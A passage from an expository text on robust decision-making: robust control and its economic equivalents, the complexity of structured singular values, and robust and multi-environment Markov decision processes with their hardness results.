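The robust controller for $\gamma^2=5$ reduces the worst ratio by a fifth and raises the average cost by only 2 per cent. The linear-quadratic controller also meets the level of 5, although it isn't designed to. Reducing the ratio to 2 raises the average cost by 24 per cent.

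The two controllers also take nearly the same amount of computation when they see the state only through noisy sensors. Both need two Riccati equations, one for control and one for estimation. According to Doyle and colleagues, the robust controller also requires the largest eigenvalue of the product of the two solutions to be below $\gamma^2$. In a continuous-time machine with all coefficients equal to 1, $\gamma$ must be above 1 with a perfect sensor and above $1+\sqrt3$, or about 2.73, with a noisy one. For some years the robust problem looked considerably harder than it was, because an earlier method from 1984 needed several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced much more complicated controllers.

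The two problems still differ slightly when designers search for the gain by trial and improvement, as reinforcement learning does. The linear-quadratic cost rises to infinity as a gain approaches the point of instability, which keeps a careful search away from it. *Policy Optimization for H2 Linear Control with H∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) shows that the robust problem has no such barrier. With $\gamma^2=5$, the cart's gain must stay above 0.5 to meet the level, but $p$ is only 2.5 at that boundary, so an ordinary downhill step could cross it. The paper also proves that two of the three search methods it studies stay within the permitted region anyway and converge to the best gain.

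### Doubts about an economic model

Economists use the same equations to describe people who distrust their own forecasts. In *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, Hansen and Sargent (2004) consider a decision maker who has one approximating model and fears that the average of its random shocks has shifted. The set of models allows every shift whose discounted total size stays under a bound. As in the H-infinity game, an imaginary opponent chooses the shift and is penalised $\theta$ per unit of its squared size, so $\theta$ corresponds to $\gamma^2$. An economist can enforce a particular bound by searching for the value of $\theta$ at which the worst shift just reaches that bound.

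Hansen and Sargent first replace $p$ with the opponent's $q$, then apply an ordinary Riccati update. A program for the ordinary problem therefore needs one extra line to solve the robust one. With $\gamma^2=5$, the replacement turns 1.725 into 2.633, and the update turns 2.633 back into 1.725. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006) relate several such games to Gilboa and Schmeidler's maximin expected utility, using relative entropy, a statistical measure of how far apart two distributions are, to limit the set of models.

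The robust rule is also the rule of someone who trusts the model but dislikes risk. Risk-sensitive control, which Jacobson introduced in 1973, minimises the expected value of an exponential of the cost. If $z$ is the cart's position after the push and $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with variance 1, then

$$2\gamma^2\ln \mathbb{E}\left[\exp\left(\frac{p(z+\varepsilon)^2}{2\gamma^2}\right)\right]=\frac{p}{1-p/\gamma^2}\,z^2+\text{constant}.$$

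The factor on the right is $q$ again, so the risk-sensitive controller has the same gain as the robust one. The condition $p<\gamma^2$ now keeps the expectation finite. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) extends the equivalence to controllers that randomise their inputs.

Minimising the expected exponential of total cost is a form of expected-utility maximisation, so here a Bayesian with one model and a suitable utility function does the same computation as the robust decision maker. The discounted version that Hansen and Sargent use departs from ordinary expected utility. Risk aversion made choosing among yes-or-no bets NP-hard, but the controller can push the machine by any amount, and with quadratic costs and normal noise the problem stays easy to compute.

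The least favourable prior also has a counterpart here. An ordinary optimiser will apply the robust pushes for $\gamma^2=5$ if it believes that the average gust starts at 0.145 times the cart's initial distance and shrinks to 42 per cent of its previous size at each step, whatever the controller does. Hansen and Sargent prove the general result and offer it as a Bayesian interpretation of the robust decision maker.

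These equivalences make it hard to tell from behaviour which rule someone follows. Hansen and Sargent describe a household that divides an uncertain income between consumption and saving. At the interest rate they assume, a household without doubts expects the gap between its consumption and its ideal level to stay constant. A household with doubts consumes less at first, and its gap is expected to shrink by 0.24 per cent per period under the approximating model. A household without doubts follows exactly the same plan as the doubtful one if it is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.9995 instead of 0.9971. The two households value risky future payoffs differently, and QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing* explains how economists can use asset prices to distinguish them.

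### Knowing which parts are uncertain

A limit on the damage from gusts also protects against errors in the model. If neglected parts of the machine turn its motion and control signals into a disturbance, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability as long as the amplification around the loop stays below 1. With a gain of 0.725, the cart's worst ratio is 2.90, whose square root is 1.70. The neglected parts can therefore amplify signals by any factor below $1/1.70=0.587$ without destabilising the cart.

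An engineer may know more about where the errors are. Suppose the cart actually follows

$$x_{t+1}=(1+\delta_1)x_t+(1+\delta_2)u_t,$$

where $\delta_1$ is an error in the cart's own motion and $\delta_2$ an error in the motor's strength. The most dangerous combination is a cart that drifts outwards and a motor that is too weak. With a gain of $K$, the cart stays stable as long as both errors are smaller than $K/(1+K)$, which is 42.0 per cent for the robust controller and 38.2 per cent for the linear-quadratic one. The small-gain theorem, which ignores this structure, guarantees the robust controller only up to 41.5 per cent.

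The worst combination is easy to see because both errors enter at the same point. In a machine with many uncertain masses and springs, a stiffer spring may help with one mass and hurt with another. Let $M$ be a matrix that describes how signals leaving the uncertain parts return to them through the rest of the machine, and let $\Delta$ be a matrix of errors with the known structure, such as one number per part on the diagonal. The structured singular value $\mu$ is defined by

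$$\frac1{\mu(M)}=\min\{\text{size of }\Delta:\ \Delta\text{ has the known structure and }I-M\Delta\text{ is singular}\}.$$

Engineers compute $M$ at each frequency where the machine might oscillate. If $\mu$ never exceeds 2, for example, the machine tolerates every combination of errors smaller than ½.

Here the two rules no longer require nearly the same amount of computation. For a single known machine, a computer can check stability quickly from the eigenvalues of a matrix. *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* (Braatz, Young and colleagues, 1994) proves that deciding whether $\mu$ reaches a given value is NP-hard when some of the uncertain quantities are real numbers, such as masses.

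Their proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether $|f(x)|$ reaches $k$ anywhere in a box, where $f$ is a quadratic function. Each coordinate of $x$ becomes an uncertain constant that can vary along its side of the box. They build a loop that multiplies a signal by $f(x)$ and returns it through one more uncertain part, whose gain is at most $1/k$. Some choice of the uncertain values makes the loop singular exactly when $|f(x)|$ can reach $k$. This problem has fewer than four times as many parameters as the quadratic one, so a fast program for $\mu$ would also solve the quadratic problem quickly.

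The problem is still hard when some parts have errors that shift the timing of signals as well as their strength. Engineers represent such errors with complex numbers. Toker and Özbay (1998) prove in *On the complexity of purely complex μ computation* that the problem is hard even if all the errors are of this kind. Braatz and colleagues mention that it is easy when $M$ has rank one, as it does for the cart.

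A Bayesian with a prior over the masses and springs can estimate the probability of instability by sampling about 26,500 machines, which is enough to get within one percentage point with 99 per cent confidence. The sample could easily miss the combination that $\mu$ is meant to detect, just as it could miss a rare disaster in a one-off plan. Choosing the best controller under this prior is harder, because the Bayesian also learns about the masses and springs as the machine runs.

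### Bounds in place of the exact value

Engineers work with bounds on $\mu$ that a computer can find in polynomial time. An upper bound is enough to certify a design, since it can only overstate the danger. Noferini and Poloni (2026), in *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited*, give the basic pair: $\mu$ is at least the spectral radius of $M$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and at most its largest singular value, the most that $M$ can stretch any vector. (The lower bound assumes that errors can be complex.) Take two uncertain parts and

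$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&10\\0.1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The largest singular value is 10, which guarantees stability only for errors below 0.1. But a signal that travels all the way round the loop grows tenfold on one leg and shrinks tenfold on the other, and a change of units can even out the two legs. If $D$ is a positive definite matrix for which $D\Delta=\Delta D$, then $I-M\Delta$ is singular exactly when $I-DMD^{-1}\Delta$ is, so the largest singular value of $DMD^{-1}$ is also an upper bound on $\mu$. Choosing $D$ with 0.1 and 1 on its diagonal turns both non-zero entries of $M$ into 1, which lowers the upper bound to 1. Since the spectral radius is also 1, $\mu$ is exactly 1, and the design tolerates errors below 1, ten times the limit from the first bound.

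Finding the best $D$ is a convex problem that standard software solves. Noferini and Poloni describe the resulting bound as tight in many practical cases, but it can be far too high when one real constant appears in several places. Suppose both diagonal entries of $\Delta$ are the same real number $\delta$, and

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of $I-M\Delta$ is $1+\delta^2$, which is never zero for real $\delta$, so no real error makes the loop singular and $\mu$ is 0. The scaled bound is still 1 because it also allows for complex errors, including $\delta=\sqrt{-1}$. An engineer relying on it would refuse to certify the design for errors of 1 or more. Bounds that use the fact that $\delta$ is real can correct this case, but deciding whether $\mu$ is zero is NP-hard for real errors. Therefore, unless P = NP, no upper bound computable in polynomial time is always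 within a fixed factor of $\mu$.

Recent work still relies on bounds. *dkpy* (2025) presents a Python package for robust control that checks the scaled upper bound at a list of frequencies. This keeps the computation short, but the check could miss a peak between two listed frequencies, so it doesn't by itself prove that the machine is stable. *A μ-Analysis and Synthesis Framework for Partial Integral Equations using IQCs* (2025) derives guaranteed upper bounds for systems with infinitely many state variables.

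*Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (2025) instead presents an algorithm that uses data to compute a lower bound. A lower bound can't certify a design, but it shows how much the upper bound could overstate the danger. If the lower bound is 1.9 and the upper bound is 2, the machine certainly tolerates errors below 0.5, and a better upper bound could raise that figure to 0.53 at most.

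## Multi-step plans when the state is visible

The cart's whole plan was described by a single number, the feedback gain, but most multi-step problems have no such formula. For example, a maintenance crew might find a machine new, worn or broken each morning and have to decide whether to run, service or replace it. Planners model such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs), which have finitely many states and actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r(s,a)$ and leads to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. The decision maker always sees the current state. A reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\beta^t$, where the discount factor $\beta$ is below 1.

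### The Bellman equation with and without a worst case

Let $V(s)$ be the highest expected total of discounted rewards from state $s$. For a planner who knows the transition probabilities, it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

A computer can start from any guess for $V$, put it into the right-hand side and repeat with the result. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\beta$. With $\beta=0.9$, 132 sweeps reduce that error by a factor of at least a million.

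Now suppose the planner knows only that the probabilities for $s$ and $a$ lie in a set $\mathcal U_{s,a}$. The robust equation adds a minimum:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\beta\min_{p\in\,\mathcal U_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big\}.$$

Each sweep shrinks the error by the same factor under the worst-case rule as under expected-utility maximisation, so the worst-case rule needs no more sweeps. Its only extra work is the minimisation inside each sweep.

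That work takes little computation in an interval MDP, where each probability has a lower and an upper limit. Suppose an action can lead to three states worth 10, 5 and 0. The planner estimates their probabilities as 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an expected value of 7. The intervals for these probabilities are 0.5 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.4, and 0.1 to 0.3.

1. Give every state its lower limit: 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. This leaves 0.3 to distribute.
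2. Raise the worst state to its upper limit of 0.3, which uses 0.2.
3. Give the remaining 0.1 to the next worst state, which then has 0.2.

The worst probabilities are therefore 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the worst expected value is 6. These probabilities depend only on how the next states rank by value, so they would be the same if the states were worth 9, 8 and 1.

*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) uses a sorting rule that gives the same result. The computer sorts all the states once per sweep. For each state and action, it then does a number of operations proportional to the number of states, as an ordinary sweep does to compute its weighted sums. With interval sets, a robust sweep therefore takes little more computation than an ordinary one.

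### Two kinds of rectangular set

The robust equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action. This is valid only if choosing the worst probabilities for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for any other pair. A set of models with this property is called state-action-rectangular. In a state-rectangular set, the probabilities can still be chosen separately at each state, but those for different actions in the same state may be linked. For example, the unknown wear on a bearing might affect what happens both when the crew runs the machine and when they service it.

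Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* why this separation makes the worst case easy to find. Once the decision maker fixes a policy, the opponent faces an MDP of its own, in which an "action" is a choice of transition probabilities. Ordinary MDPs are tractable because the decision maker can choose an action in one state without restricting the choice in another. Rectangularity gives the opponent the same freedom, so the algorithms that solve ordinary MDPs also find the worst model.

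If a state-action-rectangular set is also convex, one model in it is the worst at every state at once, and the decision maker can do no better against that model than the robust value. The least favourable prior then puts all its weight on that model, so the decision maker has nothing to learn and the best action depends only on the current state. A Bayesian with a spread-out prior over the same models would learn from every transition, and so would need more than a Bellman equation over the visible states.

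State-rectangular sets can make randomising worthwhile. Zhong and Ye give an example with $\beta=\tfrac12$. The starting state has two actions, a and b, and gives no reward. A second state gives no reward for ever, and a third gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, so it is worth 2. In one model, a leads to the second state and b to the third. In another, a leads to the third state and b leads back to the start. The set contains these two models and every mixture of them.

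Someone who always chooses a could end up in the worthless state, and someone who always chooses b could return to the start for ever. Choosing a with probability $z$ at every visit guarantees more. If $V$ is the value of the starting state, then

$$V=\max_z\ \min\Big\{1-z,\ \ z+(1-z)\tfrac V2\Big\}.$$

The solution is $z=\sqrt2-1\approx0.414$ and $V=2-\sqrt2\approx0.586$. Both are irrational, although every input is a simple fraction. A linear program with rational inputs has a rational solution if it has any, so Zhong and Ye conclude that no such program can give the exact answer for every state-rectangular problem.

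### How hard each version is

Earlier researchers mostly studied approximate answers or particular kinds of set. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) studies exact answers for sets described by linear inequalities. A few inequalities can describe a polytope with exponentially many corners, so a method that needs a list of the corners may be useless. The table shows what is known about five versions of the problem. A "memoryless" policy depends only on the current state.

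| Set of models | Evaluating one memoryless policy | Finding the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| One known MDP | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| State-action-rectangular, fixed discount factor | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| State-action-rectangular, any discount factor | Polynomial time | In NP, with no polynomial-time method known |
| State-rectangular | Polynomial time | In PSPACE |
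| Linked across states | NP-hard | NP-hard |

To evaluate a policy, Suilen and Pérez write a linear program in which the Bellman inequality must hold for every permitted set of probabilities. This gives infinitely many constraints, which linear-programming duality replaces with a few, as it did for the truck's uncertain weights. The decision problem is whether some policy guarantees at least a given value. It is in NP because one can guess a deterministic policy and evaluate it in polynomial time.

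A "no" answer also has a short proof. The worst model is an ordinary MDP, and if its best policy achieves less than the given value, no policy can guarantee that value. The problem is therefore in coNP as well as NP. If it were NP-hard, NP and coNP would be equal, which few researchers expect.

For state-rectangular sets, Suilen and Pérez turn the question into a statement about real numbers, built from addition, multiplication, comparison, "there is" and "for every". A computer can decide statements of this form with polynomial memory, so the problem is in PSPACE. This is only an upper bound, and the problem may be much easier.

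Policy iteration finds the best policy for a state-action-rectangular set. The computer evaluates the current policy under its worst model, switches each state to the action that then looks best, and repeats until no switch improves the policy. Zhong and Ye bound the number of rounds in terms of $T$, the smallest whole number for which $\beta^T<(1-\beta)/2$. This number is 29 for $\beta=0.9$ and 528 for $\beta=0.99$.

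An action's gap is the value lost by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards. Let $g$ be the largest gap among the actions the current policy uses. The policy's value is then at most $g/(1-\beta)$ below the optimum in any state. Each round multiplies this shortfall by at most $\beta$, so after $T$ rounds it is below $g/2$. Any policy that uses the action with gap $g$ falls short by at least $g$, so policy iteration has permanently dropped that action by then.

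The search thus eliminates at least one action in some state every $T$ rounds. With 100 states, four actions in each and $\beta=0.9$, there are at most 300 suboptimal actions, so the search ends within 8,700 rounds. Ordinary policy iteration has the same kind of bound, and in practice both methods usually finish far sooner.

### Parity games

The bound becomes useless when the discount factor is very close to 1. Writing down $\beta=1-2^{-50}$ takes about 50 binary digits, but $T$ is then about $4\times10^{16}$. For an ordinary MDP this doesn't matter, because linear programming solves it in time polynomial in the number of digits. Nobody has found such a method for the robust problem, and Suilen and Pérez show that finding one would settle an old question about parity games.

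In a parity game, two players move a token along the arrows of a finite graph forever. Each position has a number. The first player wins if the highest number that keeps recurring is even, and the second if it is odd. Computer scientists use these games to check whether programs meet their specifications. Deciding who wins is in both NP and coNP. The fastest known methods take slightly more than polynomial time, and it has been an open problem for decades whether a polynomial-time method exists.

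The first of the reduction's two stages, which Jurdziński published in 1998, turns the parity game into a game with discounted rewards. With $n$ positions, a position numbered $k$ can give a reward of $n^k$ if $k$ is even and $-n^k$ if it is odd. On any loop that visits each position at most once, the reward for the highest number is then larger in absolute value than the rewards for all lower numbers combined. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the loop the players end up repeating determines whether the total discounted reward is positive.

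Suilen and Pérez give the second stage, which turns the opponent's moves into uncertainty about probabilities. If the opponent could move the token to any of three positions after action $a$ in state $s$, the set $\mathcal U_{s,a}$ contains every probability distribution over those positions. The expected value is linear in the probabilities, so its minimum is at a corner of the set, where one position has probability 1, and this corresponds to a single move by the opponent. In the discounted game, both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current position, so the robust value equals the value of the game.

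The sets are state-action-rectangular and the construction is small, so a polynomial-time algorithm for the robust problem would determine the winner of any parity game in polynomial time. This is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, since parity games may turn out to be solvable in polynomial time.

### A linear program that contains the whole search

For an ordinary MDP, a linear program finds the best values by minimising the sum of all $V(s)$ subject to

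$$V(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\beta\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V(s')\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

In the robust version, this inequality has to hold only for the worst permitted probabilities. Those probabilities become unknowns along with the values, and multiplying the two makes the constraint nonlinear. Reversing the inequality doesn't help, because it then has to hold for every permitted distribution but for only one action in each state. The set of solutions is then a union of polyhedra and may not be convex.

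Zhong and Ye instead write the entire run of policy iteration as one linear program for state-action-rectangular sets, with a separate copy of the variables for each round.

1. One group holds the current policy's values. Dual variables certify the worst case of each action, and maximising the values makes them exact.
2. Another group holds the value of the best action in each state. Minimising these variables brings them down to the true maximum.
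3. A marker for each action equals 1 if the action is among the best and 0 otherwise. The constraints use a number $\varepsilon$, computed from the input, that is no larger than any positive gap that can occur between a state's best action and another.
4. The next round's policy takes the first marked action in each state.

Each step has its own objective, and the objectives must be met in order. A single sum combines them, giving each a weight so large that all the later ones together can't outweigh it. The solution contains the robust values and every optimal memoryless policy, which answers Grand-Clément and Petrik's 2025 question of whether the problem has an exact convex formulation.

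The program's size is polynomial for a fixed discount factor, but the program is hardly practical. With 100 states, four actions per state, interval sets and $\beta=0.9$, it has 11,601 rounds and about 950 million variables, and its largest weight is a large number raised to the power 58,003. Running policy iteration directly is far easier. The construction matters mainly for theory, because any advance in linear programming now carries over to these robust MDPs.

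Zhong and Ye also prove that some robust MDPs have strongly polynomial algorithms. The number of additions, multiplications and comparisons in such an algorithm depends only on the number of states, actions and constraints, not on how many digits the inputs have. An ordinary polynomial-time algorithm may need more operations when a probability is given as 0.3333333333 instead of 0.33. A strongly polynomial algorithm must also keep the numbers it produces along the way reasonably short.

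No one knows whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm. A robust MDP with one state, one action and uncertain rewards can encode any linear program, so a strongly polynomial method that handled every polyhedral set would also give one for linear programming. Researchers have therefore looked for strongly polynomial methods for particular kinds of set. In two 2026 papers, Asadi and colleagues proved that they exist for sets that limit either the largest change in any one probability or the total change in all of them. Zhong and Ye reduce the number of operations for both kinds and extend the results to sets defined by general intervals, weighted limits on total change, and Wasserstein distances. All these results assume a fixed discount factor.

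With $S$ states and $A$ state-action pairs, the bound for interval sets is proportional to $(A-S+1)(S^4+AS)$. If the probabilities are known, the $S^4$ becomes $S^3$, which is the work of solving one system of linear equations. The extra factor of $S$ arises because evaluating a policy requires searching for its worst model, which may take a number of rounds proportional to $S$.

### Running times

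Suilen and Pérez timed two robust methods for computing bisimulation metrics, which measure how differently two states of an ordinary MDP can behave. They prove that this distance equals the value of a robust MDP whose states are pairs of the original states. Their test problems came from Frozen Lake, a simple game in which a player crosses a slippery grid.

| States in the robust MDP | Value iteration (repeated sweeps) | Policy iteration |
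|---|---|---|
| 625 | 333 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 10,000 | 5,298 seconds | 392 seconds |
| 160,000 | More than two hours | Out of memory |

Policy iteration needed six to eight rounds on the first two problems, compared with 143 sweeps for value iteration. A test that discards actions early reduced policy iteration's times to 12 and 314 seconds. Policy iteration ran out of memory on the largest problem because it evaluates a policy with one very large linear program, whereas value iteration solves many small ones.

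The experiment compares robust methods only with each other, but it gives some idea of how long the minimisation takes. Frozen Lake has four moves, so each sweep over 10,000 states requires solving 40,000 small linear programs. The total time averages just under a millisecond per program. An ordinary solver would compute a short weighted sum instead of each program. Interval sets don't need linear programs either, because the sorting rule gives the worst probabilities directly.

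### When one unknown affects several states

Without rectangularity, even evaluating a policy is hard. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on a traveller moving among $n$ towns along one-way roads. The traveller starts in his home town, has no choices, and earns 1 whenever he is at home. The planner knows which roads exist but not the probability that the traveller takes each one. At every town, the probabilities of the roads leading out must add up to 1, and so must the probabilities of the roads leading in.

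The condition on incoming roads links the states, because those roads start in different towns. It also makes the traveller spend equal time, in the long run, in every town he can reach, so he returns home every $n$ steps on average or more often. The lowest conceivable expected return is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1-\beta^{\,n}}.$$

With ten towns and $\beta=0.9$, a tour that visits every town exactly once and returns home gives a return of 1.535, while a loop through nine of them gives 1.632. The opponent can reach the lower return only if such a tour exists, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard. Without the condition on incoming roads, the opponent could choose the probabilities at each town separately, and a computer could find the worst case by sweeping through the states.

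For large $n$ the two returns are almost equal, so this proof doesn't rule out a good approximation, but a proof with a longer game does. The longer game uses the logical formula from the decision-tree proof, with $m$ clauses and an unknown probability that each variable is true. In every round, chance picks a clause and draws new values for its three variables. The game ends with a reward of 1 the first time a clause comes out false, or with a reward of 0 if none has done so after $5m$ rounds. The discount factor is so close to 1 that it makes no practical difference.

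If some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause, the opponent can set the probabilities to 0 and 1 to match it, and the expected payoff is 0. Otherwise, every assignment makes at least one clause false, so each round has at least a $1/m$ chance of ending the game whatever probabilities the opponent picks, and the expected payoff is at least $1-e^{-5}$, or more than 0.99. A program that estimated the worst-case expected payoff to within 0.4 could therefore decide whether all the clauses can be satisfied, which is an NP-hard problem. If the probabilities are known, the expected payoff is quick to calculate.

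The problem can become easier to solve if the opponent can choose again at every step. Suppose a boat has to pass through two channels, and the tide carries it through the first with probability $p$ and through the second with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is between 0.2 and 0.8. If $p$ is the same for both channels, the boat gets through both with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at least 0.16. An opponent who can pick a new $p$ after seeing where the boat is would choose 0.2 for the first channel and 0.8 for the second, which lowers the guarantee to 0.04.

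Such an opponent chooses probabilities only for the current state, so links with other states no longer restrict its choice. The planner can take a separate minimum at each state, as for a state-rectangular set. The answer is correct if the tide can turn between the channels; otherwise it is too pessimistic, though still a valid lower bound.

### Uncertain rewards

Links across states cause much less trouble when the rewards are uncertain and the transition probabilities are known. Let $d(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's value is

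$$\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

which is linear in the rewards. Transition probabilities, by contrast, multiply one another along a path, as $p$ and $1-p$ did for the boat.

The achievable visit counts are the non-negative solutions of a few linear equations. If $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$, the equations are

$$\sum_a d(s',a)=\mu(s')+\beta\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)\quad\text{for every }s'.$$

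Suppose the rewards satisfy linear inequalities $Br\ge b$, which may link many states. By duality, a policy's lowest value is the largest $b^{\top}\lambda$ for which $B^{\top}\lambda=d$ and $\lambda\ge0$, where $d$ is the policy's occupancy vector. The planner can maximise $b^{\top}\lambda$ over $\lambda$ and $d$ together, so one modest linear program finds the best robust policy, which may have to randomise. If each reward has its own interval, the planner can instead set every reward to its lower limit and solve an ordinary MDP.

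### Minimax regret

Minimax regret can still be hard to compute with known transition probabilities or separate intervals. Regret is the difference in value between the best policy for the true model and the decision maker's policy, under the same rewards and probabilities. Lowering a reward may reduce the value of both policies, so the opponent can't maximise regret simply by choosing the worst value in each state.

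A set of towns is joined by $m$ two-way roads, with at least one road at every town. Each town has an unknown reward between 0 and 1, independent of the others. The decision maker has two options. In the lottery, she ends up in each town with probability $1/(2m)$ and otherwise gets nothing. In the road option, she sees a road drawn at random from the $m$ roads and chooses which of the two towns it joins to go to. There is no discounting.

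Suppose she takes the lottery and exactly $k$ towns pay 1, while the rest pay nothing. Someone who knew which towns pay would take the road option and go to a paying town whenever the road had one. If the paying towns between them touch every road, that person earns 1 and the lottery earns $k/(2m)$ on average, so the regret is

$$1-\frac{k}{2m}.$$

The opponent wants $k$ to be small but should still touch every road, because leaving one untouched lowers the informed person's earnings by $1/m$, while adding a paying town to touch it raises the lottery's earnings by only $1/(2m)$. The largest regret therefore occurs when the paying towns are the smallest set that touches every road. For three towns joined in a triangle, two are enough, and the largest regret is 2/3. In general, finding the size of the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

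So far this shows only that computing the regret of a given policy is hard. To make choosing a policy hard too, let the road option begin with an unknown probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, of ending at once with a loss of $4m$. Choosing the road with probability $x$ can then cause a regret of $4mx$. The lottery's regret is always below 1, so the best policy has $x$ below $1/(4m)$, and that policy's largest regret is within $1/(4m)$ of the lottery's.

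That is close enough to determine the size of the smallest set. A fast program for minimax regret would therefore solve vertex cover, so computing the smallest achievable regret is NP-hard. The program could also confirm that no smaller set exists, so the problem is coNP-hard too. Each unknown belongs to a separate state-action pair, so the set of models is state-action-rectangular.

The maximin rule needs no search on the same problem. In the worst case no town pays anything and the road option loses $4m$, so the lottery, which guarantees 0, is the maximin choice.

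## Planning when the environment itself is hidden

A decision maker can sometimes learn which model is correct by acting. Suppose one of $n$ MDPs is the true environment and remains so throughout. She sees the state at every step, but nobody tells her which MDP she is in. Each MDP would be easy to solve alone, but the set of models is not rectangular, so the robust rule is hard to compute.

Expected-utility maximisation becomes hard as well. A prior over the environments turns the problem into a hidden mixture, and so into a POMDP. After a move from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$, the Bayesian changes the weight on environment $i$ from $\pi_i$ to

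$$\pi_i'=\frac{\pi_i\,P_i(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_j\pi_j\,P_j(s'\mid s,a)}.$$

The best action depends on these weights as well as on the state, so the plan has to cover all possible weights. With two actions and two possible next states at each step, there are about a trillion possible 20-step histories. Researchers call this kind of planning Bayes-adaptive because it accounts for what the decision maker will learn later.

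According to Grand-Clément, maximising the average return over two equally weighted MDPs is NP-hard, and so is maximising the lower of the two returns. The minimax identity links the problems more closely, since it equates the robust value with the Bayesian's value under the least favourable prior. The Bayesian's value is a convex function of the prior, so if it can be evaluated in polynomial time, it can also be minimised in polynomial time to give the robust value. Computing the robust value is PSPACE-complete for a list of MDPs and a fixed number of steps, so the Bayesian problem has no polynomial-time algorithm either unless every problem in PSPACE has one.

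Both problems are much easier if the environments differ only in their rewards and the decision maker doesn't observe those rewards while acting. The Bayesian can then average the rewards and solve one MDP, and the robust planner can use the linear program for uncertain rewards.

### A safe with two keys

An example in Grand-Clément's notes, retold here as a story about a safe, shows how much learning is worth under each rule. In environment 1, key A opens the safe and the contents are worth 1. In environment 2, key B opens it and the contents are worth 4. The wrong key does nothing, and each step of delay halves the value of the contents.

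After one failed try, the decision maker knows which environment she is in. If she can't use the results of earlier tries, she has to choose key A with the same probability $x$ at every try. This strategy returns $2x/(1+x)$ in environment 1 and $8(1-x)/(2-x)$ in environment 2.

| Plan | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
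| A, then B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B, then A | 0.5 | 4 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| Always B | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A with probability 0.869 at every try | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With equal weights on the environments, the Bayesian planner tries B first and expects 2.25, while a planner that ignores the past can expect at most 2. The robust planner tries A first and guarantees 1, while a planner that ignores the past can guarantee at most 0.93. A Bayesian planner would try A first only if it put a weight of at least 0.8 on environment 1.

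The least favourable prior puts all its weight on environment 1, where no plan can return more than 1. Key A never fails under that prior, so the prior gives no guidance on what to do if it does. The robust rule gives little more guidance. It ranks trying A twice before switching to B equal to "A, then B", although the second try with A is pointless. The longer plan still guarantees 1 because the contents are worth 1 in environment 2 after two wasted steps. Grand-Clément proves that there is always a robust plan that avoids such waste, and a planner can find one by choosing the robust plan with the highest sum of returns.

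### Several environments instead of one

Bovy and colleagues ask whether some policy reaches a target return over a fixed number of steps in every environment on a list. This problem is PSPACE-complete for a single POMDP. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that it remains PSPACE-complete for a list of POMDPs.

The minimax identity is one way to explain why the list doesn't make the problem harder. If no policy guarantees the target, then under at least one prior with a short description, even the best policy falls short of the target on average. A computer can therefore go through all the priors with short descriptions and solve an ordinary POMDP for each, reusing the same memory.

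Some simpler kinds of process become much harder when there are several environments, as Bovy and colleagues show.

| Kind of process | One environment | Several environments |
|---|---|---|
| State always visible (MDP) | Polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| No signals at all (blind) | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| POMDP with no chance in its moves or signals | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| State visible with a probability that depends on the state | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
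| Any POMDP | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

A plan for a blind process is a list of actions, because the decision maker observes nothing she could react to. This remains true when she doesn't know which of several blind processes she is in, so a hidden mixture of blind processes is also a blind process. Some optimal robust policy is therefore a lottery over at most $n$ action lists, which a computer can guess and check, so the problem is in NP. The same argument works for POMDPs without chance moves, which always have an optimal policy with a short description. It fails for MDPs because a hidden mixture of MDPs is not an MDP.

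Planning can be hard even when the decision maker sees the state and the possible environments differ only in how they label states. For example, she may know a building's floor plan but not whether someone has swapped the room numbers. The hardness proof starts from a game in which she and chance take turns setting the variables of a logical formula, and she has to make all $m$ clauses true whatever chance does. Deciding whether she can is PSPACE-complete. In the usual proof for POMDPs, chance secretly picks one clause at the start, and she is penalised if that clause is false. If she knew which clause it was, she could set the variables to satisfy that clause and ignore the others.

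Bovy and colleagues hide the clause by shuffling labels. In the first environment, the states for clause 1 show labels from group 1, those for clause 2 show labels from group 2, and so on. Each further environment shifts the groups by one place. A label from group 1 can therefore belong to any clause, so the decision-maker's response to it must suit every clause.

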